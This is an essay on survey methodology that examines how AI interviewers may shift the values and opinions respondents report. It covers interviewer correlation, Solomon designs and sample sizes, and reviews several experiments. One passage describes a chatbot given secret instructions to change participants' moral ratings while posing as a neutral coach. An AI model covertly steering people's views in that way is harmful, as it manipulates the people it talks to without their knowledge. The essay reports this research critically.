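Almost all the online respondents in the UK survey were filling in a form. Their answers support the claim that people are more candid when no human is asking. But an AI interviewer could bring back some of the pressure to please because, unlike a form, it praises answers and asks for more.

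The direct evidence on AI interviewers mostly concerns comfort. Five of the 15 students in the study by Zhang and colleagues felt more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody seemed to be judging them. Some French voters told Geiecke and Jaravel much the same before the 2024 election. Mallory Durran of Nesta, a UK innovation agency, said in the Financial Times article republished by The Irish Times that people interviewed in languages other than English shared much more than they had face to face, while sceptics of AI still tended to answer briefly. In Nesta's early trials, some respondents used ChatGPT to look up the "right" answers, which suggests that they felt tested.

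People who feel comfortable with an AI interviewer may still not answer truthfully or thoroughly. One student in Zhang and colleagues' study said that with no person listening, they hadn't felt the need to go deeper. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025) lists sensitive topics such as money and sexuality among the cases where AI interviewers may be particularly useful, which seems right for facts people find embarrassing. The case is weaker for values, because respondents may still want to seem generous to the researchers who will read the transcript. A good test would randomly assign people to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a plain form, and ask about something the researchers could check independently, such as whether they had voted.

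### Design choices and their costs

A team can write its follow-ups in advance or let the AI improvise them. A fixed follow-up such as "Could you say more about that?" puts the same question to everyone, but it can't clear up a particular ambiguity, and it sounds silly after a long answer. Still, fixed follow-ups may lose little detail. Geiecke and Jaravel describe an experiment by Cuevas and colleagues in which people were more satisfied with an adaptive AI interviewer than with one that always asked the same follow-ups, but their answers were no richer. Geiecke and Jaravel's own interviews drew 142% more words than open text boxes, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of adapting the questions from that of asking more of them. A sensible compromise is to ask everyone the same first follow-up and let the AI improvise after that, so at least the early answers are comparable.

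Randomising the order of topics lets the team measure how order influences answers, but doesn't stop it from influencing each person. Suppose that half of 1,000 respondents discuss their hopes first and half their fears first, and that about 50% mention security. The margin of error is about 3 percentage points for the overall figure but about 6 for the difference between the two orders. Measuring the order effect as precisely as the overall figure would take 4,000 respondents. Randomising can also produce orders that make the conversation awkward.

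To limit paraphrase, a team can let the interviewer repeat the respondent's own words but forbid it to name a value the respondent hasn't named, or to agree with an opinion. However, the students in Zhang and colleagues' study took paraphrase as the sign that the interviewer was listening, and a restatement also gives people a chance to correct a misunderstanding. The team could save any value labels for the end and show them as a full list. Barari and colleagues propose such a list with the chatbot's choice as the default, though respondents may tend to agree with a default too. Written instructions probably won't be enough to enforce these limits, because Zhang and colleagues' model often broke the rule about asking one question at a time. Checking each message before sending it would be more reliable, but it would lengthen pauses that some respondents already find too long.

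A "no view" option matters most where people may have no settled ranking of their values. Fewer people may know whether they put tradition above independence than whether they like their job. Both versions of the UK survey hid "don't know" unless someone volunteered it or tried to skip the question, and on average it made up 0.2% of answers face to face and 0.1% online. An AI interviewer would have to say that "I haven't thought about it" is an acceptable answer, and not press for another. Some people who do have a view will then choose that answer because it is easier.

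Finally, the team should log every message, the instructions and the exact version of the model. The platform that Barari and colleagues used didn't record which type of follow-up the chatbot had asked, so coders had to work it out afterwards. When Wuttke and colleagues tried GPT-5 shortly before their 2026 study, the interviewer lost focus and asked too many questions, so they stayed with the older GPT-4o for the typed interviews. Without a record of the version, the team could mistake a change in the interviewer for a change in the public. A log also makes it easy to check whether the AI led the respondent, by seeing which of them first used a word like "security". But the team then has to protect a detailed record of people's private lives and pay someone to read at least a sample of it.

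## Testing whether the interview changed the respondent

Even with a complete log, a team can't tell what the respondent would have answered without the interview. To estimate that, the team needs answers from comparable people who weren't interviewed.

### Why before-and-after answers are not enough

The simplest test is to give people a values questionnaire, interview them, and give them the questionnaire again. Suppose their average rating of independence rises from 5.0 to 5.6 out of 7. The interview may have caused the rise, but so may the first questionnaire, because rating independence may have kept people thinking about it. The first questionnaire can also hide a change if people remember their earlier rating and repeat it to seem consistent.

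Ratings can change between the two questionnaires for reasons other than the interview. News of layoffs could make everyone value security more. Extreme ratings also tend to move back towards the average (regression to the mean), because some of them were accidents. A person who misreads the scale and gives independence a 1 will probably rate it higher next time, with or without an interview.

McCambridge, Butor-Bhavsar and colleagues (2011) explain in *Can Research Assessments Themselves Cause Bias in Behaviour Change Trials?* that behavioural scientists introduced control groups about a century ago because they had noticed that a first test can change people. If a team randomly picks half the participants to skip the interview, and everyone fills in both questionnaires, then the news, regression to the mean and the first questionnaire should affect both halves alike.

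The first questionnaire may still change how people respond to the interview. Someone who has just ranked their values might defend that ranking, while someone who hasn't might follow the interviewer's lead. The experiment would then measure the interview's effect on people who have just filled in a values questionnaire, which most respondents don't do before an interview.

### The Solomon four-group design

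In 1949 the psychologist Richard Solomon proposed randomising who takes the first test as well as who gets the treatment. For an AI interview, this gives four groups. The averages in the last column are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Group | First questionnaire | AI interview | Final questionnaire | Final rating of independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire and interview | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5.6 |
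| Interview only | No | Yes | Yes | 5.2 |
| Questionnaire only | Yes | No | Yes | 5.1 |
| Neither | No | No | Yes | 5.0 |

The people who had neither give the best available estimate of V(0), the values people report without an interview. Comparing them with the interview-only group gives the effect of the interview by itself, 5.2 − 5.0 = 0.2 points. Comparing them with the questionnaire-only group gives the effect of the first questionnaire, 0.1 points. Among people who filled in the first questionnaire, however, the interview appears to add 5.6 − 5.1 = 0.5 points. The difference between the two estimates of the interview's effect is the interaction:

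(5.6 − 5.1) − (5.2 − 5.0) = 0.3

Because the team assigned people to groups at random, the first group would have started at about 5.0. A before-and-after study of that group alone would have found a rise of 0.6 points, three times the effect of the interview itself.

Real interactions can be larger than this. McCambridge and colleagues describe a Norwegian study in which Kvalem and colleagues trained secondary-school students to teach their peers about sex. Six months later, students who had been sexually active before the study reported whether they had used a condom the last time they had sex. Among those who had filled in an 80-item questionnaire at the start, 70% of the trained students had used one, compared with 51% of the untrained. Among those who hadn't, the figures were 43% and 52%. The training seemed to raise condom use by 19 percentage points among students who had filled in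 the questionnaire and to lower it by 9 points among those who hadn't.

Kvalem and colleagues thought the questionnaire had prompted students to reflect on their own behaviour, and that this reflection made the training work. That is plausible, but the result comes from a subgroup of 403 students, only 49 of whom had the training without the questionnaire. Dropout rates may also have differed between groups. The differences in outcome were no longer statistically significant after 12 months.

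Such interactions don't seem to be common. McCambridge and colleagues found only ten suitable Solomon studies and called the evidence of interactions meagre. But their review included only studies of behaviour, and they note that earlier research found assessment had larger effects on thoughts and feelings. Values are closer to thoughts and feelings than to behaviour, so the review offers little reassurance for research on values.

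A test of an AI interview also needs a delayed follow-up, because an effect that lasts a month matters more to respondents than one that lasts ten minutes. All four groups could repeat the final questionnaire four weeks later. But answering it right after the interview may help fix a new view in place, so the team could randomly assign half of each group to answer only at four weeks. The team should also analyze people in their assigned groups, even if they quit the interview halfway. Otherwise it would compare people patient enough to finish the interview with everyone in the control group.

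The control group's activity determines what the experiment measures. Comparing interviewed people with people who only wait shows the total effect of the interview. If the control group answers the same opening questions on a plain form, the comparison shows what the AI's follow-ups add. A team that wants to interview everyone can interview the control group after the last questionnaire, though people who know an interview is coming may start thinking about their values early.

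### How many people the test needs

Researchers usually plan for 80% power, meaning that if the interview really has an effect of a given size, the study has an 80% chance of detecting it. For a comparison of two equal groups at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the significance level, and 0.84 comes from the power. Detecting a shift of 0.4 standard deviations requires about 98 people per group, and a shift of 0.1 requires about 1,570. If a quarter of the participants drop out before the follow-up, the team has to recruit about 130 people per group for the larger shift and about 2,090 for the smaller one. The standard deviation on the seven-point immigration question that Austin and colleagues used was about 1.9 points, so a shift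 of 0.1 standard deviations is about a fifth of a point.

Interactions are harder to detect because they involve four uncertain averages instead of two. Detecting an interaction of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 3,140 people in each of the four groups, or 12,560 in total. Most human interviewers couldn't interview that many people, but Claude interviewed more than six times as many in a week, so an AI company could easily run a large enough test.

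Despite its drawback, the first questionnaire reduces the number of participants a study needs. If people's first and final scores correlate at r, adjusting for the first score multiplies the required sample by 1 − r². With a correlation of .7, the study needs about 800 people per group instead of 1,570. A team with few participants may therefore prefer to give everyone the first questionnaire and accept that it can't test for an interaction. A team with many participants could instead drop the first questionnaire and compare people who were interviewed with people who weren't.

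Small studies can easily miss real effects. *Sports App Involvement and Core Literacy in Physical Education and Health*, a Solomon experiment with university students, ended with 25 to 29 people per group. A comparison of two groups that size has 80% power only for effects of about 0.75 standard deviations or more. A nonsignificant difference therefore doesn't show that an interview is harmless. To support that claim, a team should decide in advance on the largest shift it would tolerate and then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit.

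### When asking about an act changes it

Asking people about an act can change how often they do it. Psychologists call this the question-behaviour effect. *Using the question-behavior effect to change multiple health behaviors* mentions an experiment in which students who answered questions about their intentions to exercise reported 12% more exercise two months later. In another experiment, questions about drinking reduced alcohol consumption by 18% after a year.

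In *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015) combined 116 tests and found that asking such questions changed behavior by an average of 0.24 standard deviations. The effect was larger for socially desirable acts, for easy acts and among students. They found little support for any of the four psychological explanations they examined, such as the discomfort of contradicting one's own prediction.

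Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, combined 43 trials with more than 100,000 participants, including only randomised trials with health outcomes. The average effect of asking questions was 0.06 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.09). They also found signs that studies without an effect were less likely to be published. The average effect was −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) in the six trials whose researchers had registered their plans in advance, and 0.09 in the other 37.

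The result from the six trials deserves extra weight because advance registration makes it harder to pick a favourable outcome afterwards. But one very large trial supplied two-thirds of the participants, and results differed a good deal between trials. When Miles and colleagues selected the trials with the lowest risk of bias, the effect was still 0.07. They concluded that the effect is real but small and inconsistent. Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) had already argued, in a commentary on the review by Wood and colleagues, that the case for using questions to improve public health was limited.

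This is mostly good news for researchers who want to ask questions without changing people. If the true effect is 0.06, it would take about 4,360 people per group to detect it reliably. Interviews had no larger an effect than questionnaires, averaging 0.02 across seven trials. However, those seven trials had fewer than 2,000 participants in total and took place before today's AI interviewers existed. The behaviours in these trials are also weak evidence about value priorities. Someone who flosses more after answering questions about flossing probably valued healthy teeth all along, and the questions reminded them to act on it.

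### What happened when an AI asked for reasons

The experiment by Austin and colleagues at Ohio State University and the University of Houston is the most direct test of an AI interviewer's effect on later answers. In December 2024 they recruited 2,243 American adults from an online panel. The closed questions asked whether undocumented immigrants should have a way to stay legally if they meet certain requirements, and whether higher tariffs would be good or bad for the country. Each had seven possible answers. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of five versions:

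- the closed questions only
- each closed question, then a fixed question asking why the respondent held that position
- each closed question, then an AI interview about the answer
- an AI interview about each issue, then the closed question
- the AI interviews only

At the end of the survey, after items on personality and politics, respondents answered the closed questions again (or for the first time, if they had done only the AI interviews). This comes close to a Solomon design, but it lacks a group that had no interview and saw the closed questions only at the end.

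To measure polarisation, Austin and colleagues calculated how far each answer was from the middle of the scale, then subtracted the first distance from the second. Moving from "agree" to "strongly agree" counts as +1, and scores can range from −3 to +3. Switching from "somewhat agree" to "somewhat disagree" counts as zero, so the measure misses some changes of mind.

People who answered the closed questions and then spoke to the AI became more polarised on immigration than people who answered only the closed questions, by 0.064 points (95% interval 0.007 to 0.123). On tariffs, the difference was 0.045 points. The paper gives the interval as 0.02 to 0.090, but the lower limit is oddly close to the estimate and may be a misprint for 0.002. Both effects are small. The immigration figure is equivalent to a net shift of about 6 in every 100 people moving one step further from the middle because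 of the interview.

The AI may not have caused this polarisation. The fixed question about people's reasons increased polarisation by 0.057 on immigration and 0.024 on tariffs. Both intervals just include zero, but the estimates are so close to those for the AI that the experiment doesn't show a difference between the two. Giving reasons is probably enough to make some people more certain. Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (2025) reports the polarisation after the AI interviews but leaves out the similar figures for the fixed question, which makes the effect look more specific to AI than it was.

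There is better evidence that the AI interview made people more likely to change their answers. On immigration, the share who changed their answer at all was 13 percentage points higher after an AI interview than with closed questions alone, and 6 points higher after the fixed question than with closed questions alone. On tariffs, the differences were 8 and 3 points.

Starting with the AI interview had a larger effect on one issue. People who discussed immigration with the AI before seeing the closed question supported legal status more than the other groups did, by 0.35 points on a seven-point scale (interval 0.13 to 0.57). This shift is about 0.18 standard deviations, and because it goes in one direction, it would bias a poll's overall result. Nothing similar happened on tariffs. The closed question in this version also began by reminding people that they had "discussed this and thought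 it through", so the interview may not explain the whole difference.

Open pressure from the AI probably doesn't explain much. The researchers had told it not to ask leading questions, and although it broke some instruction in about half of the interviews, it was nearly always by asking two questions at once. An automated check flagged the AI for correcting respondents in about 6% of interviews and for pushing back in about 5%, but many of the flagged pushbacks were only requests for an example.

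The whole study took place in a single session, so nobody knows whether the changes lasted until the next day. The two closed questions also measured attitudes to specific policies, not value priorities.

### When talking to an AI shifted value priorities

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, measured value priorities directly. Their AI was a thinking partner that helped people decide how to advise someone else, so the experiment shows how a conversation with an AI can affect values but doesn't test the effect of a research interview.

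The participants were 200 American adults. In each of three rounds, they read a real dilemma from Reddit, wrote at least 30 words of advice and filled in a values questionnaire. All three dilemmas set personal ambitions against obligations to other people. One was about a better-paid job in a city away from the poster's partner.

In the second round only, 150 participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini before writing their advice. They exchanged at least five messages or talked until they reached a ten-minute limit. The researchers told the AI not to recommend an action or settle the dilemma, and their instructions named no values. The other 50 participants read a fixed text that the researchers had compiled from the output of the same three systems. Because this control group also read AI-written considerations, the experiment measures what conversation adds to reading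 them.

The questionnaire describes people with various goals and asks how similar they are to the respondent, on a scale from 1 to 6. Rahman and colleagues split its 57 descriptions into three matching sets of 19, so nobody rated the same description twice. This is a useful way to stop people from repeating remembered answers. The researchers then subtracted each person's average rating, so that the scores reflect priorities. The main outcome was personal focus:

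personal focus = (4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (conservation + self-transcendence) / 2

Self-enhancement covers achievement and power, and self-transcendence covers care for others. Openness means openness to change, which includes independence and seeking new experiences. The 4 and 3 are the numbers of descriptions for each group of values. The effect of the conversation is the change in this score from the first round to the second, minus the control group's change.

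All four groups began on the social side of the scale, with average scores between −0.29 and −0.47. After the conversation, personal focus had risen relative to the control group by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini. The effects were 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37 standard deviations, much larger than the typical question-behaviour effect. The increase came mostly from self-enhancement. Participants didn't report caring much less about other people, but care for others fell in relative importance as their other ratings rose.

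By the third round, which involved a new dilemma and no AI, the differences from the control group had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08 points, and none was statistically significant. The gap had largely closed within a single task of about six minutes. Roughly a third of the narrowing came from the control group, whose scores rose by 0.11 points between the second and third rounds while scores in the three AI groups fell by 0.20 to 0.27, so the smaller gap doesn't mean that everyone had returned to their starting scores. The reported significance levels also imply a margin of error of about 0.26 points on each comparison, so a smaller effect could have persisted.

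The agreement between the three AI systems is encouraging, but less so than agreement between three separate experiments, because all three comparisons use the same 50 control participants. If those people happened to change less than usual, all three effects would look too large. The second round also lasted 12 to 14 minutes for people who talked to an AI but 9 minutes for the control group, who read the text, so extra time spent thinking about the dilemma could account for some of the shift. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend controls that take the same amount of time.

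The researchers suggest that the shift towards personal focus reflects the Western values that others have found in AI output. The experiment didn't test this explanation. Perhaps the AI systems spent more time on the job, the scholarship or the new flat than on the family members who would be affected. Either way, a system that never told anyone what to value still moved people towards a personal focus, so instructing an AI interviewer to stay neutral doesn't guarantee that it won't influence respondents.

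Participants' ratings of the AI's quality, likeability and trustworthiness didn't significantly predict whose priorities changed. High satisfaction after an interview is therefore weak evidence that the interview didn't change a person's priorities.

Every participant filled in a values questionnaire in the first round, so the study can't show whether people who hadn't done so would have reacted differently. In interview studies, a values questionnaire given straight after the conversation may record priorities that fade within minutes. Rahman and colleagues suggest that anyone who uses an AI to learn people's values should also measure those values beforehand, by some independent method, or after a delay.

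### Chats designed to persuade

The effects of deliberate persuasion seem to last longer. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 participants recruited through the University of Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight actions were, from 1 to 9. In one, a judge takes a criminal case in which his friend is the defendant. Participants discussed four of the actions for five minutes each with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their rating. If the first rating was above 5, the chatbot argued for leniency, and if it was below 5, for strictness. After rating each of the other four actions, participants chatted about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

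Forty-seven people returned after about two weeks. Their average rating of the actions on which the chatbot had urged leniency fell from 7.5 to 7.0 right after the chat and was 6.8 at the follow-up. The chatbot had also urged 26 of them to be strict about other actions, and their average rating of those rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. Ratings of the control actions hardly changed in the short term.

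The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to move even without persuasion. To account for this, Teng and colleagues compared the persuaded ratings with control ratings that had started on the same side of 5. Right after the chat, only the persuaded ratings had changed, so the immediate effect looks real. Over the next two weeks, however, the high control ratings also fell, which the researchers attribute to regression to the mean. Some of the apparent lasting effect would therefore have occurred without persuasion. The researchers also describe the effect as growing over time, but the ratings at two weeks did not differ significantly from those right after the chat. Choosing the chatbot's direction at random for each person would have avoided most of these problems.

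The control chats weren't about the actions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of persuasion from the effect of spending five minutes on a moral question. A neutral discussion of the judge and his friend might also have changed some ratings, and an interview is closer to that than to persuasion.

The chatbot's methods should still worry anyone who designs interviews, because most of them are ordinary interviewing techniques. Its instructions described it as a neutral coach that should restate the event, ask for the participant's reasons, offer a comparison and end each turn with a question, without ever revealing which way it was pushing. Participants found this chatbot no more or less convincing than the one that talked about pets, and Teng and colleagues infer that they hadn't noticed the influence. If they're right, researchers can't rely on respondents to report a biased interviewer,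 though asking participants directly whether the chatbot had tried to change their minds would have given better evidence.

Besides persuasion, differences in what the studies asked may also explain why these effects lasted two weeks while those in the thinking-partner experiment faded within minutes. Teng and colleagues asked about the same eight actions every time, so participants could remember an argument about the judge, or their own last rating, and repeat it. Rahman and colleagues used new descriptions after a new dilemma, so a remembered answer would not have helped. A conversation could therefore give someone a lasting opinion about one judge without lastingly changing how they rank their values. An interview team can check for this by asking, in its delayed follow-up, both about subjects that came up in the interview and about values that did not.

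## Estimating the shared bias when one AI interviews everyone

A randomised experiment can show how an interview changes people on average, but most studies interview everyone and have no comparison group. Their readers have to judge from the interviews alone how far off the results might be. This is especially hard when a single AI did all the interviews, because every answer may contain the same error. An error shared by all measurements from one instrument is a correlated instrument bias, and a larger sample doesn't average it out.

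### How the error depends on the number of interviewers

Suppose interviewers ask people how important security is to them. Each recorded answer has three parts:

answer = population mean + interviewer bias + individual variation

Interviewer bias is the amount by which an interviewer raises or lowers the answers of everyone they talk to. An interviewer who sounds concerned whenever money comes up might raise people's answers by 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. Individual variation covers all the differences between the answers of people who had the same interviewer, including differences caused by passing moods and misread questions.

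The interviewer correlation, ρ, is the share of the variance in answers that is due to which interviewer asked. If the total variance is 1, the biases have variance ρ and the individual variation has variance 1 − ρ. Now let k interviewers share n respondents equally and at random. Assume that the interviewers' biases are independent of each other and average zero across all the interviewers the team might have hired. Averaging over k interviewers divides the first variance by k, and averaging over n people divides the second by n:

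variance of the mean = ρ/k + (1 − ρ)/n

Recruiting more people shrinks only the second term. With one interviewer, the variance can never fall below ρ.

Survey researchers usually write this as a design effect, which they owe to the statistician Leslie Kish. It is the variance of the mean divided by 1/n, the variance that n unrelated answers would give. If each interviewer does m = n/k interviews, multiplying the formula above by n gives:

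design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of unrelated answers that would give an equally precise estimate. Olson, Smyth and colleagues (2020), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Research on Interviewer Effects*, consider interviewers who each do 50 interviews when ρ is 0.02. The design effect is 1.98, so the variance almost doubles and the standard error grows by 40%.

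### How large ρ is for human interviewers

According to Olson and colleagues, published values of ρ run from 0.001 to 0.20 and above, with medians typically below 0.02. Beullens and Loosveldt (2016), in *Interviewer Effects in the European Social Survey*, averaged ρ over 48 questions in each of 36 countries and found values from about 0.01 in Iceland to 0.28 in Lithuania. Interviewers mostly worked in one area, so some of their apparent influence could be real differences between places. But in the countries with the highest values, adjusting for region and population density usually removed only a small part of the variance between interviewers.

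Values interviews may be towards the upper end of this range. *Interviewer effects on abortion reporting* says interviewers are more likely to cause errors on questions that are complex, sensitive, non-factual or open-ended, and a question about what someone wants from life can be all four. In *The influence of interviewers on survey responses among female sex workers*, 16 interviewers in Zambia each interviewed at least 60 women. Despite careful training, differences between the interviewers accounted for a sixth of the variance in answers on average, and for almost a third on psychological ill-health and violence.

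The table shows how different values of ρ would affect a study of 80,000 people, about the size of Anthropic's. These values are illustrative because nobody knows ρ for Claude. Standard errors are in units of the answer's standard deviation.

| ρ | Standard error, 1,000 interviewers | Effective sample, 1,000 interviewers | Standard error, one interviewer | Effective sample, one interviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
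| 0.001 | 0.004 | 74,000 | 0.03 | 990 |
| 0.02 | 0.006 | 31,000 | 0.14 | 50 |
| 0.10 | 0.011 | 9,000 | 0.32 | 10 |
| 0.20 | 0.014 | 4,800 | 0.45 | 5 |

At ρ = 0.02, 80,000 interviews split evenly among a thousand interviewers would give the precision of 31,000 independent answers. If a single interviewer did them all, they would give the precision of 50. The first thousand interviews would already give the precision of 48, so the other 79,000 would add the equivalent of only two more independent answers.

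In Anthropic's interviews, 22% of respondents raised a concern about jobs and the economy. The usual margin of error for a sample that large is about 0.3 percentage points, but with one interviewer it would be about 2.6 points if ρ were 0.001 and about 11 points if ρ were 0.02.

*Interviewer Effects in Standardized Surveys* (Ackermann-Piek, Schröder and colleagues, 2019) gives a rule of thumb that a ρ below 0.05 is low and needs no action. It also recommends limiting each interviewer to 10 to 50 interviews. The rule makes sense for surveys that follow this recommendation, but not for one interviewer talking to 80,000 people.

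### Why one interviewer cannot reveal its own bias

Repeating the study wouldn't reveal the large standard errors in the last two columns. If Anthropic interviewed a fresh sample of 80,000 similar users with the same model and instructions, the two averages would typically differ by about 0.005 standard deviations, because both would contain the same bias. The 0.14 describes how much the result might have changed with a different, equally reasonable interviewer. Repetition therefore makes the result look reliable without testing the interviewer's effect, which is the most likely source of error. The bias could even grow between rounds if people's answers reflect what the model learned from earlier ones.

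Researchers estimate ρ by dividing the variance between interviewers by the total variance, so they can't estimate it from a study with only one interviewer. The average in such a study is the population mean plus that interviewer's bias, and researchers can't tell from the transcripts how much of it is bias.

ρ could be higher or lower for AI interviewers than for human ones. A text interviewer has no accent, age or skin colour for respondents to react to, and it doesn't get tired or rush through the last interviews of the day. But an AI that improvises its follow-ups has more opportunities to influence answers than a human who reads standard questions aloud. Random variation in a model's wording does little to reduce the shared bias. If Claude pursues a remark about money in some interviews but not others, this adds to individual variation, but its average tendency to pursue such remarks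 is the same for everyone.

There seems to be no published estimate of ρ for AI interviewers. Comparisons with human interviewers have mostly measured other things, such as interview quality. Guven, Gårdhus and Bjerre-Nielsen (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, found that a small open-weight model asked more than twice as many questions per interview as human interviewers and drew about 65% more text. *AInterviewer* (2026), which reports on the same comparison, found no significant difference in how specific or relevant the answers were. These measures are useful, but an answer can be long, specific and relevant and still lean in the direction of the interviewer's questions.

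### Why adding more models helps less than it seems

A team could divide its interviews among several AI models instead of using only one. If their biases were independent, five models would cut the bias variance to a fifth, and at ρ = 0.02 the effective sample would rise from 50 to about 249. But different models may lean the same way. If each pair of biases has correlation r, the variance of the average bias is:

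bias variance = ρ × [r + (1 − r)/k]

As the number of models, k, grows, the second term in the brackets approaches zero, leaving rρ. With five models and r = 0.6, the effective sample size is about 73, and adding more such models would never raise it above about 83.

Nobody has measured r for interviews, so the best evidence comes from other tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. In a second set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, against 13% for random guessing. More accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

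Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés suited job descriptions, and compared the ratings with their own. This task is closer to an interview because it calls for judgment. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors correlated at about 0.65. This probably overstates the error the models share, because each model's error is measured against the same human rating. If the human misjudged a résumé, every model appears to make the same mistake. Still, the result suggests that 0.6 is not an extreme assumption for r.

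The problem seems to persist in newer models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one of its 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Researchers can detect these shared errors by looking up the right legal answers, but they couldn't look up whether five AI interviewers were right to agree that people in some country care most about security.

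Errors on a test show whether models share mistaken beliefs, but an interviewer also has to decide what to say next. The main experiments in *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. The researchers compared the answers using software that converts each text into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some models shared whole phrases, and two models from the same developer gave an identical motto for a self-help page.

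Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that such scores exaggerate how alike the models are, because two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when they express different ideas. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8, a level that the original study had used as a sign of convergence. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remained. Neither team collected human answers for comparison, and people asked for a metaphor about time might also often think of a river.

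The critique is persuasive about the scores, but its own data show striking agreement among models. Across 15 models from three companies, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. If AI interviewers converge on follow-up questions in the same way, most of them would ask about family when a respondent mentions saving time. That might be a sensible question, but it would push answers in one direction whichever model the team had picked.

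The experiment by Rahman and colleagues comes closest to testing this on values. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all moved people's priorities towards personal goals, by about 0.37 points on average, so dividing the participants among the three would barely have reduced the shift. However, all three were compared with the same control group, which makes their agreement weaker evidence of a shared bias than it seems.

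### Anthropic's argument about hopes and fears

Claude asked about hopes before fears, which could by itself have linked the two. Anthropic doubted that this explained the whole link, because an effect of the interview's structure should be about equally strong for all five pairs of benefits and harms. Instead, respondents raised both the benefit and the harm 1.6 to 3.0 times as often as expected by chance, depending on the pair. For example, 16% of respondents raised emotional support and 12% raised emotional dependence, so about 1.9% would have raised both if the two were unrelated. Anthropic reports that 22% raised at least one, which implies that about 6% raised both, or three times as many.

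But the same push on every respondent can produce very different ratios, because the ratio depends on how common each benefit and harm is. Half of all respondents mentioned saving time, so the ratio for that pair could not exceed 2 even if everyone who mentioned the harm had also mentioned saving time.

Suppose that hopes and fears were unrelated before the interview. Suppose also that, for every pair of a benefit and a harm, the question about fears prompted 30% of the people who had raised the benefit, and would not otherwise have mentioned the harm, to mention the harm. The 30% is invented for illustration, but the other percentages are Anthropic's.

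| Benefit and matching harm | Raised the benefit | Raised the harm | Ratio from a uniform push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning, and losing the habit of thinking | 33% | 17% | 2.1 |
| Better decisions, and unreliable answers | 22% | 37% | 1.4 |
| Emotional support, and dependence | 16% | 12% | 2.9 |
| Saving time, and productivity that proves illusory | 50% | 18% | 1.8 |
| Economic empowerment, and displacement | 28% | 18% | 2.1 |

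A uniform push from the interview gives ratios from 1.4 to 2.9, nearly the range Anthropic observed. The range alone therefore doesn't show that anything besides the interview affected the results.

Anthropic's detailed results are better evidence for its case. The link was weakest for the economic pair, with a correlation of 0.16 against an average of 0.25 across the pairs. The uniform push would have produced a correlation of about 0.31 for the economic pair. Anthropic's explanation for the weak link is plausible: independent workers were more than three times as likely as employees of institutions to report real economic gains, while the fear of displacement was spread fairly evenly across jobs. A fixed question order wouldn't produce that pattern. Anthropic also found that people who were enthusiastic about emotional support worried more about becoming dependent on it than about losing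 access to it. This supports its case too, because a question about what would go against their vision invited them to complain about losing access.

If one interviewer tends to draw high answers to two questions and another tends to draw low answers to both, the questions will appear related even if they aren't. Beullens and Loosveldt found that 70% of the significant relationships in the European Social Survey became weaker after they accounted for who did each interview. In Kosovo, the average relationship shrank by 37%. Anthropic's study doesn't have this problem, because a single interviewer that raised everyone's answers by the same amount wouldn't make answers to different questions appear related.

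But Claude also improvised follow-ups, so it could have asked about dependence whenever someone described being lonely, but rarely about layoffs when someone described starting a business. That would produce the pattern Anthropic observed, with a strong link for emotional support and a weak one for the economy.

Anthropic could test this without human interviewers. It could ask half the respondents about their fears before their hopes, without referring to a vision, and forbid Claude to introduce a benefit or harm that the respondent hasn't mentioned. If hopes and fears still occurred together about as often, the interview would be unlikely to explain the pattern.

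### When the bias cancels

A shared bias matters less when researchers compare groups. If group A and group B both talk to the same interviewer, the difference between their average answers is:

(mean of A + bias in A) − (mean of B + bias in B)

If an AI interviewer biases two groups' answers equally, the bias cancels when the groups are compared. Suppose the interviewer adds 0.3 points to everyone's rating of security, so that nurses average 5.3 instead of 5.0 and teachers 4.9 instead of 4.6. Both averages are too high, but the gap between them is still 0.4. This is a good reason to trust a single-interviewer study's comparisons of how much groups care about something more than its estimates of how many people care about it.

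An interviewer that behaves identically with two groups can still change the gap between their percentages. Suppose 20% of one group and 80% of another would mention family unprompted, and the interviewer gets a tenth of the remaining people in each group to mention it. The figures become 28% and 82%, so the gap shrinks from 60 points to 54.

The bias doesn't cancel if the interviewer behaves differently with the two groups. Language is an obvious reason why it might, because Claude interviewed people in 70 languages. The model could be more formal in Japanese than in English, for instance, or translate "security" with a word that suggests the police more than savings. Let r now be the correlation between the interviewer's biases in the two groups, and assume that ρ is the same in both. The variance that remains in the comparison is then:

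2ρ(1 − r)

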